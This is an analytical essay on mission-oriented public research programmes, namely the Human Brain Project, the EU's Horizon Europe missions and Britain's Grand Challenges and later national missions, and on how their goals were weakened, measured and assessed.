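In February 2013, President Obama repeated Battelle's figure, rounded to $140 for each dollar invested, when he argued for research to map the brain. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission had chosen the Human Brain Project for funding.

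### A brain within ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a small piece of a rat's brain on an IBM supercomputer. In a 2009 talk he proposed to simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and promised, "We can do it within 10 years." At various times he said that the model would speed up drug discovery, replace some animal experiments, help explain Alzheimer's disease and lead to faster computers.

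The Commission was then looking for "flagship" projects that would help European industry catch up with American computing. According to Scientific American, a secret jury of 25 experts, including at least one neuroscientist, picked Markram's proposal and one on graphene from six finalists. Each project was to receive about €1 billion over ten years. Christoph Ebell, who later became the brain project's executive director, told the magazine that so much money gave everyone a reason to keep promising more.

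The European Commission was offering only about half of the Human Brain Project's €1 billion. Frégnac and Laurent (2014) put the Commission's contribution to the core team at about €430 million in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* The rest depended on scientists across Europe winning grants from their own governments and then joining on the project's terms.

The formal goal was also more modest than Markram's talk. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the proposal, which was for a shared computing infrastructure that would help scientists "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". These were two very different aims. Engineers can tell when shared infrastructure is running, but "ultimately" set no date for the emulation, and nobody had defined what would count as one.

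### The open letter

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013. The following spring, its leaders planned to drop the programme on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces memory, attention and thought. Its 18 principal investigators resigned. On 7 July 2014, 154 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). They objected to the project's narrow aims and its management, and threatened to boycott the grants on which half the budget depended. More than 750 people had signed the letter by September.

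Frégnac and Laurent, one of whom had signed, set out the scientific objection. A large simulation is useful only if real data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. Nobody had a detailed map of the connections between human neurons, and the project had stated no biological hypotheses. BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project* reported that Markram likened the criticism to the backlash against the genome project. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and that its difficulties had been mostly technological.

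The project then agreed to mediation. In March 2015 a committee of 27 scientists issued a report that, with two members dissenting, agreed with the critics on almost every point. Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and some of it went to their own projects. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards and reported to them. The cancer virus programme had similar conflicts of interest forty years earlier.

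The committee called the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project*, 2015). It also found the project's promises for health overly ambitious. It recommended fewer activities and concrete objectives that the project could reach in the time available. It fully supported the work on databases and software, as did several of the critics.

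Most accounts blame Markram's management, and better management would probably have prevented the boycott. But it would not have given the project a way to test whether a simulated brain was correct, and the lack of a test made the management problems harder to fix. When the board cut cognitive neuroscience, it was judging what mattered for simulating a brain, and neither side had a measure that could settle the dispute.

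### From simulation to infrastructure

A 22-member board replaced the Human Brain Project's three-person executive committee, and cognitive neuroscience returned to the core programme. The project gradually merged its six computing platforms into one service, EBRAINS, which gives scientists access to brain data, software and supercomputers.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, after receiving €607 million from the EU and involving more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions. The researchers did not simulate a human brain, but they produced over 3,000 publications, 12 spin-off companies and about 160 software tools.

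Pipa and colleagues, the panel the Commission appointed to evaluate the project, were very positive. They singled out a three-dimensional atlas with more than 200 maps of brain areas, and two computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, whose chips imitate networks of neurons. They also praised software that models an individual patient's brain to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. A French trial of that software planned to enrol 356 patients. Viktor Jirsa, who leads the work, presented the first findings in December 2025. A year later, Horizon Magazine's *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain* still described testing operations on a virtual brain as a goal he was working towards.

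Defenders say the project changed how neuroscientists work. Thomas Skordas, a senior Commission official, argued in an article on Redian News that when the project began, hardly anyone believed big data and supercomputers could simulate the brain's functions. Katrin Amunts, its final scientific director, credits it with a pioneering role in digital brain research in Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion*. Both had a stake in the project, but other scientists do use its atlas and shared tools.

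It is less clear how many people use them. The project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. Pipa and colleagues report 8,475 users, but warn that the figures don't separate people who logged in once from regular users, and that nobody knows exactly how many came from outside the project. They also found that the work on artificial intelligence was fragmented and that use of an early platform for hospital data was limited.

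The panel's members had helped review the project while it ran, and their listed interviews were with people inside it. Their praise of the infrastructure is credible because they could inspect it. Their praise is weaker evidence that the project was worth €607 million, because they did not compare it with ordinary neuroscience grants.

### Why bases are easier to count than brains

A finished base was a good unit of progress because another laboratory could check it, its cost was easy to calculate, and it added to everyone else's work. If one centre finished a million bases on chromosome 7, the project had a million fewer to do.

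The number of neurons is a poor measure of how closely a simulation resembles a real brain. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the K computer in Japan to simulate 1.73 billion neurons, about 2 per cent of the number in a human brain. The team connected the neurons at random because it wanted to test the software and the machine. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a more recent simulation of a mouse's cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer, with about 10 million neurons. This had fewer than a hundredth as many neurons, but most neuroscientists would consider it closer to a real brain because it used biological data on the cells and their connections.

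A map of the connections between neurons would not be enough to simulate a brain. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, but when the Human Brain Project began, no simulation could reproduce everything the worm does. Nobody knew how much more detail a model needed. It might need the chemistry inside each cell, or it might work without it. The answer probably depends on whether the model has to predict seizures, explain memory or control a robot, and each of these goals would have been a different project with a different test.

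The genome project had other advantages, including more money and a technology that already worked. But its planners also promised only the sequence and left other scientists to explain how genes cause disease. If they had promised those explanations too, they would have been in much the same position as Markram.

Brain research can also have goals of this kind. In 2024 a large collaboration, partly funded by the American BRAIN Initiative, published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Researchers can count the neurons they have traced and check one another's tracing, although the map alone does not explain how the fly thinks. The BRAIN Initiative faced similar scepticism in 2013, but its managers spent a year asking neuroscientists what it should aim for and settled mainly on better tools.

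Researchers still aim to model the whole human brain. Markus Diesmann, who worked on the K computer simulation, now leads a German plan for a simulation at the scale of the whole human brain, according to Futurism's *Computer Brain*. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a privately funded "digital twin" of the brain, an AI model that it will train on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. The Stanford team could at least measure its progress by testing how well the model predicts scans it has not seen, though a model could predict scans well without showing how the brain produces them.

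## The five Horizon Europe missions

In September 2021 the European Commission launched five missions under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. They cover cancer, adaptation to climate change, climate-neutral cities, oceans and fresh waters, and soil, and all have a 2030 deadline. They are the most direct attempt so far to put Mazzucato's framework into practice. Four have a numerical headline target, so outsiders can track their progress more easily than they could track the Human Brain Project's. But most of the targets are counts of plans, sites or participants, and the EU could meet several of them without making Europe's soil healthier or its cities cleaner.

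### How the goals became easier

The EU went from broad areas to specific goals, as Mazzucato's 2018 report had advised. The European Parliament and national governments agreed on five "mission areas" in 2019 and wrote them into the law that governs Horizon Europe. For each area, the Commission appointed a board of about fifteen outside experts, who consulted the public and proposed a mission in September 2020. Commission officials then spent a year turning the proposals into implementation plans. This process was much more open than the selection of the Human Brain Project by a secret jury.

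Some goals became easier to meet during that year. The soil board had proposed that at least 75 per cent of the EU's soils be healthy by 2030, but the Commission launched a mission to set up 100 "living labs and lighthouses". A living lab is a group of sites, such as farms, where researchers and land users test methods together, and a lighthouse is a single site that demonstrates good practice. The cancer board had wanted to save more than three million lives, but the final goal was to improve the lives of more than three million people.

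The soil board's target was probably impossible. The Commission considers about 60 per cent of EU soils unhealthy, soil recovers slowly, and millions of farmers and landowners decide how to treat it. Officials can at least set up living labs from their own budget. The Human Genome Project's planners similarly promised a sequence and left cures to others. But any laboratory could use the sequence as soon as it was public, whereas a living lab in Denmark does little for soil in Spain unless Spanish farmers apply its findings.

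The Commission has worded the adaptation goal in several ways. Its launch-day brochure, *EU Missions* (2021), promised to "make 150 regions and communities climate resilient". In 2023 the Commission described the aim as supporting at least 150 regions to become resilient. Its website, *EU Missions in Horizon Europe*, now offers "to guide at least 150 communities" through understanding their risks, preparing for them and trying out solutions. The brochure may have simplified the goal, so the Commission may not have formally changed it, but only the brochure's wording promises that the regions and communities will become resilient.

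The ocean mission has no headline number. The targets in its plan come from other EU policies, such as halving plastic litter at sea and protecting 30 per cent of the EU's seas. These are more demanding than a target number of living labs, and the litter target describes the condition of the water. But it is hard to credit the mission with progress towards them, because they belong to laws and strategies that would exist without it.

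### From a mission to a project

Each mission has a manager and a deputy inside the Commission, a small secretariat, a board of outside advisers and a steering group of officials from several departments. In its plan for the missions, the European Commission (2021) also wanted them to use regulation as well as research and to involve national governments, regions, investors and local communities, so mission managers depend on many people who don't work for them.

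For the first three years, the law limited missions to 10 per cent of the budget of Pillar II, the part of Horizon Europe that funds joint research on social and industrial problems. By the end of 2025 the EU had signed 321 mission grants worth €2.48 billion, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026). This was a little under 5 per cent of the value of all Horizon Europe grants, and averaged about €100 million a year for each of the five missions over five years. The Human Brain Project received about €61 million a year from the EU for a narrower aim than that of the mission to restore the ocean.

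Most of the money reaches projects through ordinary calls for proposals. Officials divide the mission into objectives, and every year or two they publish a work programme that lists topics, budgets and closing dates. Groups of universities, companies and public bodies from several countries then apply, and independent experts score the proposals. About one eligible proposal in five has won a grant, compared with one in seven for Horizon Europe as a whole.

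The adaptation mission, for example, has three objectives: helping regions understand their climate risks, planning routes to resilience for at least 150 of them, and running at least 75 large demonstrations. A call for demonstrations might produce projects on flood-proof buildings, drought-resistant crops and new kinds of insurance. Good proposals that don't get funded receive a "Seal of Excellence", which applicants can show to other funders. The European Commission (2026) reported that by January 2026 the mission had more than 60 projects with a combined budget of over €580 million.

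All of this closely resembles targeted research. A mission should differ in having a manager who watches the whole portfolio and can move money within it. In 2023 the Commission was still promising its mission managers "intelligent monitoring and intervention tools", so they presumably did not have good ones. Horizon Europe grants also run for several years under signed agreements, so if a flood barrier performed badly, the manager could not simply give the rest of its budget to the team working on crops.

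### One hundred cities

The cities mission aims for 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030, the clearest goal of the five missions. The Commission invited applications in late 2021, and 377 cities applied. In April 2022 it chose 100 EU cities, which have about 12 per cent of the EU's population, and 12 more from countries associated with Horizon Europe. The 100 include at least one city from every member state.

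The cities receive mainly advice rather than money. NetZeroCities, an EU-funded support organisation, provides advisers, training and an online portal. In 2023 it selected 53 cities for pilot grants of €0.5 million to €1.5 million each. A grant of that size can pay for a small team and a trial in one neighbourhood, but the city must find other funding to replace its buses or insulate its housing.

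Each city writes a Climate City Contract with local businesses and residents. Sweden was the first to try such contracts, with nine cities in 2020. CORDIS's *EU missions to address climate change in cities and regions* explains that the contract contains an action plan for reaching climate neutrality and an investment plan for funding it. The Commission's research centre, the European Investment Bank and outside financial experts review both. If they approve, the city receives a Mission Label, which is meant to help it attract loans and private investment.

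The contract is not legally binding. A city that misses its 2030 target will have broken a political promise, but no court can make it do more. The label recognises that a city has successfully developed its contract, according to e-mc2's *EU Cities Mission marks milestone*, which reproduces a Commission announcement from when 103 cities had the label. A city can therefore earn it before its emissions have fallen.

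For a city to be "climate-neutral", the Commission's 2021 guidance for applicants asked for net zero greenhouse gas emissions within the city's boundary. A city counts emissions from fuel burned there for heating, transport and industry, from waste and land use, and from the electricity and heat it brings in. It need not count emissions from making the food, steel and clothes that its residents buy from elsewhere. This is a sensible rule for a city government, which has little influence over a foreign steelworks, but it means that a rich city can be climate-neutral while its residents remain responsible for large emissions elsewhere.

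Because the target is "net" zero, the city can balance its remaining emissions by removing carbon or paying for cuts elsewhere. NetZeroCities has generally assumed that a city will cut its emissions by about 80 per cent and offset the rest. A city that emits a million tonnes a year would then have 200,000 tonnes to offset. If a hectare of growing forest absorbs ten tonnes a year, which is a fairly generous estimate, the city would need 20,000 hectares of new forest, nearly twice the area of Paris.

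Even a real fall in emissions would be hard to attribute to the mission. If half of a city's emissions come from coal-fired electricity and the national government closes the coal plants, the city's total could fall by almost half without any action by the city. A city that does a lot to cut emissions may also miss its target because the national grid still relies on fossil fuels. To separate the mission's effect from national changes, an evaluator could compare the 112 chosen cities with similar ones among the 265 that applied and were not chosen. The Commission presumably picked the stronger applications, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be much better than looking only at the chosen cities.

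### What the assessments found

The law required the European Commission to assess the missions by the end of 2023. Its review, *EU Missions two years on* (2023), reported that they were progressing in line with their plans and appeared "to be on track to achieve their 2030 targets". On the next page, the Commission admitted that it did not yet have a coherent and consistent way to monitor the missions, which makes it hard to see how it could have had much evidence that they were on track. Most of the progress in the review consisted of sign-ups, pledges and new committees. For example, 308 regional and local authorities had signed the adaptation mission's charter, and supporters of the ocean mission had pledged €3.72 billion.

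The review was more informative about problems, reporting that many participants found the missions' governance cumbersome, complex and opaque. Private companies were hardly involved, and the missions had attracted little money from outside Horizon Europe. The Commission conceded that the system had no proper forum for discussing a lack of progress or changing direction. This is a serious weakness because Mazzucato's answer to the criticism that governments prolong failing programmes depends on managers noticing failure and acting on it.

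The Commission nonetheless proposed raising the missions' share of Pillar II to 11 per cent until 2027 and adding a sixth mission, the New European Bauhaus, on architecture and neighbourhoods. The New European Bauhaus became a separate funding scheme instead. Each mission assessed itself, and the recommendations came from Commission staff, the mission managers and the chairs of the boards, all of whom had some reason to want the missions to continue.

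In 2024 an expert group advised the Commission on how to monitor the missions, but the monitoring framework was still unfinished in April 2025, almost four years after the missions' launch and with a little over five left. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), published that month, was noticeably less favourable than the previous assessment. The missions' projects had produced 33 peer-reviewed papers, and only 20 per cent of respondents were satisfied with the missions' progress. By November 2024 no city had officially become climate-neutral.

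These three figures are weaker evidence of failure than they appear. It was unrealistic to expect a city to reach neutrality six years early, and a better measure would have been how far emissions had fallen in the 100 cities since 2022. The satisfaction figure is poor, but it measures opinion, and some respondents may have known little about the missions.

By January 2026 the number of papers reported by mission projects had risen to 206. This was about 1 per cent of all Horizon Europe papers, although the projects accounted for nearly 5 per cent of the grant money. Mission projects started later than many others and often test existing ideas in real places, so they are likely to produce fewer papers. Papers also measure research activity rather than progress towards goals such as restoring rivers. Still, the low count suggests that the missions are funding relatively little new science.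 That may be the right choice if the main obstacles are money and politics, but it would then be odd to fund the missions from a research budget.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Commission, which runs the missions. Academic researchers have mostly studied how the missions were designed and governed, because there are few results to study. Only 14 per cent of all Horizon Europe projects had finished by January 2026.

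### The figures of September 2026

On 14 September 2026 the Commission announced that all five missions were making progress and that the adaptation mission had already exceeded its target. The figures in the table come from The Brussels Times' *EU climate resilience targets surpassed as Horizon Missions eye 2030 ambitions* (2026).

| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Position in September 2026 | What the figure measures |
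|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Support at least 150 regions and communities in becoming climate-resilient | 292 authorities have carried out adaptation measures | Activity |
| Cities | 100 climate-neutral cities | 107 cities have signed contracts | Activity |
| Cancer | Better lives for more than 3 million people | 2.3 million people by 2030 from current work | A forecast of the promised change |
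| Oceans and waters | Restore the ocean and waters | 121 solutions tested at 349 sites | Activity |
| Soil | 100 living labs and lighthouses | 45 living labs, with more than 500 sites | Activity, which is also the goal |

The adaptation figure is more informative than the earlier count of signatures because it covers authorities that have carried out a measure, not just signed a charter. But a town that has planted trees to shade its main square has carried out a measure, and it may still flood. The Commission has exceeded a target for supporting authorities, but it has not shown that 150 regions are resilient, and to do so it would first have to define "resilient". Some of the 292 authorities would surely have acted without the mission, since towns were building flood defences long before it began.

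The 107 city contracts are also an achievement of sorts, since almost all of the 112 cities now have a plan that outside reviewers could examine. The Commission projects that the plans will cut emissions by 76 per cent by 2030. Even if the cities carry out everything they have planned and the projection is right, they will still have about a quarter of their emissions left to offset. The projection is therefore evidence that the cities will miss the goal as most people would understand it, although a cut of 76 per cent in eight or nine years would be extraordinary.

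More than €13 billion in investment, some of it still in development, supports the plans. That averages about €120 million a city. If insulating a flat and replacing its boiler costs €40,000, €120 million would pay for 3,000 flats and leave nothing for transport or power. Cities will presumably find other money, and national governments or private owners may pay for much of the work, but the sum still looks small beside a promise to remove almost all emissions within four years.

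The cancer figure comes closest to measuring what the mission promised, but it is a forecast, and it depends on what counts as an improved life. The mission covers prevention, early detection, treatment and support for families. Someone whose tumour is found in time by a new screening programme gains far more than someone who receives a better leaflet, but a simple headcount would count both equally. Doctors diagnose about 2.7 million cancers in the EU each year, so the target is roughly the number of patients diagnosed in one year.

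John Bailar, the critic of the American War on Cancer, would have looked at the death rate instead. That measure would be too blunt here, because a programme of about €100 million a year could do a lot of good without visibly changing a continent's death rate. A fairer measure would multiply the benefit that trials have shown for each new test or treatment by the number of people who received it. The Commission also expects projects that have not yet begun to raise the total above three million, but anyone whose forecast falls short can say that later projects will make up the difference.

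Of the five figures, the one for soil most directly measures what its mission promised, which was living labs. It is also the least reassuring about soil itself. The Commission expects a further 60 to 70 sites to be working by 2028. If it means living labs, the total will pass 100 two years early, and the mission will have met its target even if 60 per cent of EU soils are still unhealthy. A 2025 EU law requires governments to monitor soil and aims for healthy soils by 2050. The data from that monitoring would be a much better guide to whether the mission was worthwhile.

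The ocean mission's "digital twin" of the ocean, a computer model for predicting and managing conditions at sea, is behind schedule. In 2023 the Commission wrote that the model would be operational in 2024. It now says that people can use the core system and that the model will be fully operational by 2030, though some of the difference may come from the change from "operational" to "fully operational". The mission's other figures describe tests and efforts to copy them in 86 regions, and don't show whether European waters contain less plastic or more fish.

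Counting activity is reasonable early in a mission, when there may be nothing else to measure. NASA counted engine tests long before it counted landings, but its engineers could explain how each test brought a landing nearer, and they knew fairly well what remained to be done. The Commission has not shown a similar link between 121 tested solutions and a restored ocean. With about four years left, it should by now be publishing each city's emissions and each river basin's pollution alongside the counts of contracts and sites.

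### After 2027

Horizon Europe ends in 2027, three years before the missions' deadlines, so the missions' last three years depend on a programme that the EU has not yet agreed. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor, also called Horizon Europe, with €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, twice the present budget before adjusting for inflation. The proposal keeps the missions in a part called "Competitiveness and Society", alongside research on global challenges and the New European Bauhaus.

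The proposal also suggested several "moonshots", including making Europe the first to put fusion power on the grid, by 2034. The European Court of Auditors pointed out in *Opinion 02/2026* (January 2026) that the end date of ITER, the partly EU-funded international fusion project, had just been delayed by 17 years to 2059. Another fusion design might be ready sooner, but the auditors were right to find the two dates hard to reconcile.

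The auditors did not judge the missions, but their main criticism of monitoring in the next programme applies to the missions too. Most of the proposed indicators count outputs, such as the number of companies that receive support, and the auditors considered this insufficient for judging performance. The EU could therefore repeat the missions' biggest weakness in the next programme.

National governments have been less generous than the Commission. In June 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired their meetings, suggested a little under €168 billion (News.at, *EU-Forschungsbudget*, 2026). On 26 June the governments agreed a partial negotiating position (Κωστάκη, *Το Συμβούλιο της ΕΕ συμφώνησε στη θέση του για το νέο πρόγραμμα*, 2026) but left the overall funding for later.

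The European Parliament's research committee wants more money and more influence for scientists. On 10 November it voted 67 to 1, with 18 abstentions, for a €200 billion budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The committee asked for firm budget guarantees for the European Research Council, which funds investigator-initiated research, and the European Innovation Council, which helps inventions reach the market. It also wanted a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on priorities and help write the calls for joint research. René Repasi, who led part of the work, argued that researchers were "best placed to judge" which questions had the most long-term potential. This is the traditional argument for letting scientists choose what to study, and it is in tension with the programme's funding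 of missions.

The full Parliament still has to approve the committee's position, and talks cannot begin until governments agree on the EU's whole budget for the period, which may take a while. On 25 November, members of the Parliament warned António Costa, who chairs the meetings of national leaders, that they would not approve the budget unless it grew, according to Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026). Until the two sides settle the total, the 112 cities cannot know how much help they will get in the three years when they are supposed to eliminate most of their emissions.

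## The UK Grand Challenges and later national missions

In November 2017 Theresa May's government published an industrial strategy with four Grand Challenges: artificial intelligence and data, the ageing society, clean growth, and the future of mobility. Six months later May gave each a mission with a deadline between 2030 and 2040. Boris Johnson's government dropped the strategy in March 2021, half a year before the EU launched its own missions. Britain is therefore a useful case for studying what happens to missions after the politicians who set them leave office.

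### Four challenges and five missions

Nesta's *Grand Challenges are so 2017. Bring on the missions* set out the four missions in the week Theresa May announced them. The government later added another on industrial clusters, which the law firm Mills & Reeve lists alongside the others.

| Grand Challenge | Mission | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data | Transform the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases | 2030 |
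| Ageing society | Give people at least five extra healthy, independent years of life, and narrow the gap between rich and poor | 2035 |
| Clean growth | At least halve the energy use of new buildings | 2030 |
| Clean growth | Create a net-zero industrial cluster, and a low-carbon one by 2030 | 2040 |
| Future of mobility | Lead the design and manufacture of zero-emission vehicles, and make all new cars and vans effectively zero-emission | 2040 |

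Four of the five missions include a measurable outcome. The exception is the AI mission, whose wording does not specify how much treatment would have to change to count as transformed.

University College London set up a commission to advise on the missions, led by Mariana Mazzucato and David Willetts, a former science minister. The UK government's *The Grand Challenges* lists the commission among the experts that officials worked with. Mazzucato (2025), in *What we can learn from our journeys to the moon*, recalls that the previous approach had often involved "a random list of sectors that lobbied their way to the top". She and Willetts wanted the sectors to work on shared problems instead. When the commission published its report in May 2019, they asked for a "full and ambitious settlement" in government spending reviews to make the strategy last, according to Research Professional News,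 but it ended less than two years later.

It is unclear why ministers preferred these goals to others. A contributor to the UK government's industrial strategy blog (2018) asked for more rigour and openness about the criteria, pointing out that AI is a technology with many uses whereas ageing is a social change. In March 2020 members of the House of Lords asked how widely the government had consulted before choosing the challenges. Rosamond Roughton, the official responsible for the ageing challenge, did not think it had consulted widely, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). Her colleague George MacGinnis partly disagreed, because he thought an earlier government study of ageing had drawn on a broad range of people.

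### The Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund

The government created the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund to pay for research that would support the Grand Challenges. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, ran it from 2018. The fund had 24 "challenges" of its own, which were programmes on narrower subjects such as batteries, plastic packaging and low-cost nuclear power. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation's management of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* (2021) gives the fund's budget as £3.0 billion over eight years. By January 2021 it was supporting 1,613 projects, from a £24,000 study of virtual reality to a £111 million battery centre in Coventry.

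The fund started quickly by paying for 596 projects that officials chose from recently finished competitions because they suited the new strategy. Later rounds were very slow. In the third, 72 weeks passed between inviting ideas for challenges and approving them, and UKRI then took another 31 weeks, on average, to assess an application and make an offer. Together, these stages took about two years of the twelve that the missions for 2030 allowed.

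UKRI was also short of staff. At one point it had about 60 per cent fewer than it thought the third round needed, and it took 37 weeks on average to find a permanent director for a challenge. Mazzucato's framework depends on managers who know their portfolio well enough to move money within it, and many of these managers arrived late.

The auditors' most important finding was that the projects' results were hard to connect with the fund's objectives. All five objectives concerned how companies and universities did research, such as how much businesses invested and whether small firms worked with large ones. A project to develop a raspberry-picking robot could have met several of these objectives. None of the objectives covered whether people were ageing in better health or new buildings were using less energy.

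The fund did well by those objectives. Puri, Urwick and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact Evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* that private investors put in £6.25 billion, against a target of £2.82 billion. Three years after joining a project, companies had attracted 57 per cent more outside investment than similar companies whose applications had failed. Projects also rose an average of 2.4 steps on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a product in normal use.

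The comparison with failed applicants makes this better evidence than anything yet available on the EU missions. It may still overstate the fund's effect a little, because assessors chose the winners for the quality of their plans, and matching similar companies cannot fully correct for that. Companies in the fund raised £3.6 billion of outside investment in the three years after they joined. Puri and colleagues attribute about £1.2 billion of it to the fund, much less than the £6.25 billion figure. By their count, the government had put in £2.6 billion, although some of that paid for research centres and university work whose benefits the £1.2 billion leaves out.

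Few of the results had reached the market. Mowery and colleagues had warned that most technologies lack the guaranteed customer that Apollo had. More than half of the organisations said that a lack of money made it hard to exploit their results once a project ended, and there was little support for the last two steps of the scale, where a company has to certify a product and build the first plant. Puri and colleagues recommend that similar programmes reserve 15 to 20 per cent of their budgets for this stage, and they left value for money to a later study.

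The fund continued after the strategy it belonged to had ended, and most of its last challenges ran until March 2025. Puri and colleagues found that changes in government policy had nonetheless created uncertainty, especially in industries where products take a long time to develop. The vaccine factory the fund supported in Oxfordshire received £65 million in 2018, and the government gave it another £93 million in May 2020 so that it could open sooner. Its owners sold it to Catalent, an American manufacturer, in 2022, before it had opened.

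### Five more healthy years

By March 2020, less than two years after May announced the ageing mission, the country was not on track to meet its target and had "gone backwards", Roughton told the Lords. She explained that the Grand Challenge was meant to sell products and services for older people, at home and abroad, while its mission was meant to improve health, and that success in one would not necessarily bring success in the other. Officials had a plan for the business side, but on the health side they were still working on the government's response to a consultation about preventing disease.

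The part of the Challenge Fund most closely tied to the mission had £98 million, or about £8 for each person over 65 in the country. MacGinnis, who ran it, thought the five years were still a worthwhile goal, even if they looked "less deliverable" than before.

The Lords committee's report concluded that the government would miss the target, according to UK Parliament. THIIS's *Lords' report highlights need for more government effort in improving health* states that men would need 75 years at the current rate to gain five more years of healthy life, and that women's prospects were getting worse. Aging Analytics Agency's *Review 2035 Target Response to Recommendation* quotes the committee's finding that the government "does not appear to be monitoring progress towards the mission".

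The promise of five extra healthy years outlasted the strategy. It had been in the Conservatives' 2019 manifesto, and in October 2021 a peer asked whether the government still stood by it (Parallel Parliament's *Ageing* (2021) reproduces the debate). Four months later, Johnson's government included five extra healthy years by 2035 among twelve new missions for "levelling up" poorer parts of the country. Labour then won the 2024 election with a promise to halve the gap in healthy life expectancy between England's richest and poorest regions.

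Healthy life expectancy in the UK fell to 60.7 years for men and 60.9 for women in 2022–24, from 62.9 and 63.7 a decade earlier, according to the Health Foundation's *Healthy life expectancy trends in the UK* (2026). Reaching five years above that earlier level by 2035 would require a gain of between seven and eight years in about a decade. The gap between the poorest and richest tenths of areas in England has also widened, to about 20 years. Officials measured the mission by a slightly different statistic, life expectancy without disability, but the mission seems unlikely to be on track by any measure.

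The research programme did not cause this decline and could hardly have prevented it. The Health Foundation calculates that healthy life expectancy would be about a year and a half higher if people aged 25 to 49 had reported the same health as that age group did ten years earlier. More than half of the fall therefore came from this group, whom new products for pensioners would not have helped much.

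Responsibility for ageing policy is still unclear. The Centre for Ageing Better's *A Missed Opportunity* reports that when another parliamentary committee examined the government's preparations for an ageing society, its request passed through three or four departments before a Treasury minister accepted it.

### The last petrol car

The target for cars has changed several times. The government first proposed to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2040 in July 2017, before the industrial strategy existed. A committee of MPs called the plan "vague and unambitious" the following year, according to Driving.co.uk's guide *2035 petrol and diesel car ban*. Johnson moved the date to 2035 and then, in November 2020, to 2030, with some hybrids allowed until 2035. Rishi Sunak moved it back to 2035 in 2023, according to Motoring Research's *What will the 2035 petrol and diesel car ban mean for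 you?*. Labour restored 2030 for petrol and diesel cars and kept 2035 as the date by which every new car and van must be zero-emission. Parkers reported that Labour's transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, blamed the Conservatives for "moving goalposts".

Since 2024 a legal mandate has supported the target by requiring manufacturers to make electric cars a rising share of their sales, from 22 per cent at the start to 80 per cent in 2030, or pay for falling short. Labour may now lower the 2030 figure itself. Salisbury (2026), in *Reports suggest government set to cut 2030 EV sales target to 60%*, covered claims in November that ministers would do so. Robinson reported in *No decision yet on ZEV Mandate electric car sales targets relaxation* that the prime minister replied that he had not decided. Nigel Topping, who chairs the government's climate advisers, opposed any weakening of the mandate.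 He wrote to Alexander, in *Nigel Topping CMG to the Rt Hon Heidi Alexander MP*, that the market for electric cars was growing faster than the mandate required.

A 60 per cent share in 2030 would still fit the plans of May's government, whose 2018 strategy, *Road to Zero*, aimed for at least 50 per cent of new cars, and as many as 70 per cent, to be ultra-low-emission by then. The mandate is the most likely reason that the car target has survived five changes of prime minister while the ageing target remains only as a phrase. A minister who wants to weaken the mandate has to change the rules in public, and companies that have already spent money on electric cars will complain. The ageing mission lapsed without anyone having to announce it.

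The mission contributed little to this, because the 2040 date was set before it and the later changes owed more to the 2050 climate target that May put into law in 2019. The mission also aimed for Britain to lead the world in making these vehicles, which meeting the sales target would not ensure, since the cars could all be imported. The Challenge Fund's £318 million battery programme may have helped with this second aim.

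### Labour's five missions

Keir Starmer announced five missions in February 2023 and brought them into government in July 2024. They were faster economic growth, clean energy, safer streets, more opportunity, and a better National Health Service. These were aims for the whole government and mostly did not depend on research. Clean power by 2030, the mission with the clearest deadline, mainly requires wind farms and power lines that engineers already know how to build.

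In December 2024 Starmer's *Plan for Change* turned the missions into milestones, among them 1.5 million new homes in England, 13,000 more neighbourhood police, and hospital treatment within 18 weeks for 92 per cent of patients. These are much easier to check than "an NHS fit for the future", but narrower. Labour had promised to deal with the social causes of bad health, but according to the King's Fund, a health think tank, the government's ten-year health plan contains little about them, and waiting times became the main political target.

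The Labour Party's *NHS Online* reports more than five million extra appointments in the government's first year and 370,000 fewer people on waiting lists. However, by July 2026 the Health Foundation (2026) thought the waiting-time target increasingly looked like "a long shot" and described the wider health mission as "so far largely abandoned". The Horizon Europe soil mission similarly shifted its focus from healthy soil to the number of living labs. In both cases, officials chose something they could count and control, and the original problem got less attention.

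Each mission was overseen by a board of ministers, usually chaired by the head of the lead department. The boards were supposed to make departments work together, but the 2025 spending review still allocated money to departments. If the health board had decided that better housing would prevent more illness than extra operations, it would have had to persuade one minister to give up money for another's programme.

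Little research money was tied to the missions at first. The October 2024 budget set aside at least £25 million to start a research programme for them, and ministers later promised £500 million. By comparison, UKRI spends roughly £9 billion a year. The National Audit Office has since recommended that UKRI and the science department set out which government priorities UKRI should support, which suggests they had not clearly agreed on them.

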